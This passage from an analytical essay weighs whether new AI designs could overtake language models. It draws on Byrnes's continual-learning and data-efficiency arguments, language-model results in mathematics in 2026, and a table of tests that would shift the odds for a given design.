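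Alexander also expects a new approach to start roughly where language models stop improving. Companies have little reason to switch while larger models keep getting better. If that progress ended, they would try the proposals already available, using data centres they had already built. This gives toy demonstrations a modest use, because a good one could add its design to the proposals companies would try.

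### What language models did in 2026

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never scale to superintelligence. He also expected them to remain research tools, like search engines and programming software, rather than become autonomous researchers. The second forecast looks much weaker after 2026. Language models have learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and solved open problems in mathematics. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, and the proofs have versions in the Lean language that a computer can check.

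As Willison notes, OpenAI didn't report how many other problems the model had failed to solve at that price, so its success rate is unknown, as it is when an architecture's builders publish only their best demonstrations. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that mathematicians tried on 67 problems, is a more informative example. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

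Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of an important problem that can stay unsolved despite a large prize. A better learning algorithm could stay hidden for a long time in the same way. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis had instead produced significant progress on a related problem. AI that can advance research mathematics could plausibly help find a better learning algorithm too. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care who or what found the algorithm, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards.

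People may still contribute more than the prompts suggest. For the August work, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cautions that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking solutions. This expertise is another form of designer's knowledge and should be examined as closely as the hand-made symbols in an ONA experiment.

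Even so, these results change what a small demonstration has to achieve. In 2010, when a program learned simple games with little help, there were few general programs to compare it with. Now the obvious baseline is a language-model agent that can also write software and prove theorems. A new design needs to do something this agent can't, or do the same things with far less data or computation.

### Can frozen models keep learning?

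Critics think small problems don't test learning over long periods. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. He argues that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old match an expert who has spent 20 years in a field.

Byrnes imagines sealing a data centre full of geniuses for the equivalent of 100 years. People sealed in for that long would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doubts that language models with fixed weights could do this, however much text they can read at once. A network can learn to imitate an expert, but he thinks a network with fixed weights can't imitate the millions of weight changes that produced the expert.

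In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes applies a similar argument to mathematics. AlphaZero went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in at most 72 hours of training. Language models absorb human knowledge from text, and reinforcement learning then changes them comparatively little. Byrnes argues that mathematicians can follow the models' new results using concepts they already have. He was thinking mainly of one result, on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and acknowledges that mathematicians are still puzzled about how the models found some others.

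Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2026, is one piece of evidence on the other side. It trains a second network to turn a document into a small change to a language model's weights, without separate training for each document. Byrnes replied that this is not what he means by continual learning, because new concepts must be able to build on earlier ones without an obvious limit.

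Nothing Byrnes's critics cite has met this demanding standard. But his argument applies to models with fixed weights. He accepts that it doesn't cover a system that keeps collecting new data and retraining itself, and he leaves open whether such a system could work. Cursor already retrains its code-suggestion model several times a day, though only for one narrow task. The argument is therefore a good reason to study continual learning, but it doesn't show that the solution must replace language models.

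### How much data should learning take?

The other common criticism is that language models need far too much data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is about 50,000 to a million times as much.

Larger networks learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. He relies on the formula for prediction error that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022:

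$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When developers divide their computation well between size and data, the two fractions are roughly equal. An infinitely large network would remove the first fraction, so the second could double without increasing the total error. With *β* at about 0.28, the network could then reach the same error with about one-twelfth of the data. Patel estimates a reduction of about tenfold, which is tiny compared with the gap.

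*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most comparisons of how much data people and deep learning systems need are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years learning about objects, movement and other people. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised objects such as ladders and enemies in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise them. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two minutes for the original.

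The essay also cites EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero that plans in a learned world model. After about two hours of play per Atari game, it reached a median score of 129% of the human baseline, but it still did badly at some games that require long exploration. The author expects further gains in data efficiency to require more computation, and thinks training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card.

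In the comments, Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's driving practice with a company's driving data is unfair, but says a fair comparison still favours the brain, because nobody has trained a general learning algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then taught it to drive in 30 hours. He also notes that deafblind people receive far less sensory data than others but are about as capable, except where sight or hearing is directly relevant.

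Prior knowledge explains much of the largest gap, but no AI system has passed the fair version of the driving test. EfficientZero V2 shows that a network can learn one game quickly, but it doesn't show that the network can apply what it learns to a very different task.

Whether the gap matters depends on the goal. Patel points out that companies can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so a system that learns slowly can still be profitable at common tasks. In a reply to Patel, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research, while existing methods already produce results.

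### Evidence that should change minds

The following results would change the odds for a particular design much more than another solved gridworld:

| Test | Raises the odds | Lowers the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Increase experience or computation 10,000-fold | Scores on hidden tasks keep rising | Scores level off, or rise only when people add rules |
| Introduce a new kind of task | The agent learns it faster because of what it learned before | The agent has to start again |
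| Compare with a language-model agent that has the same information and budget | The design does more, or needs far less data | The language-model agent does as well with ordinary notes |
| Remove the part that supposedly makes the design general | Performance drops, and the drop grows with scale | A simpler version does as well |
| Let another group choose the tasks | The result holds | The design works only on its builders' tasks |

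Results from language models should also count as evidence. If the models stopped improving for several years despite much more computation, the case for a different approach would be stronger, but that would not favour OaK over Hyperon or Monty. If language-model agents spent months developing a new field and kept building on their own concepts, critics would lose their best argument that such learning needs a different design.

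Observers could test Byrnes's forecast by watching what happens after a brain-like system first does valuable intellectual work that language models can't. Superintelligence within two years, after little further research, would support Byrnes, while ten years of useful but limited systems would support Christiano.

Builders who expect late success should say in advance when continued failure would count against their approach. Sutton and Javed came close to doing so in 2026, when they hoped to have their solution to catastrophic forgetting working within a couple of years. If it still doesn't work in large networks by the end of 2028, the delay should lower confidence in their approach, though it wouldn't prove the approach wrong.
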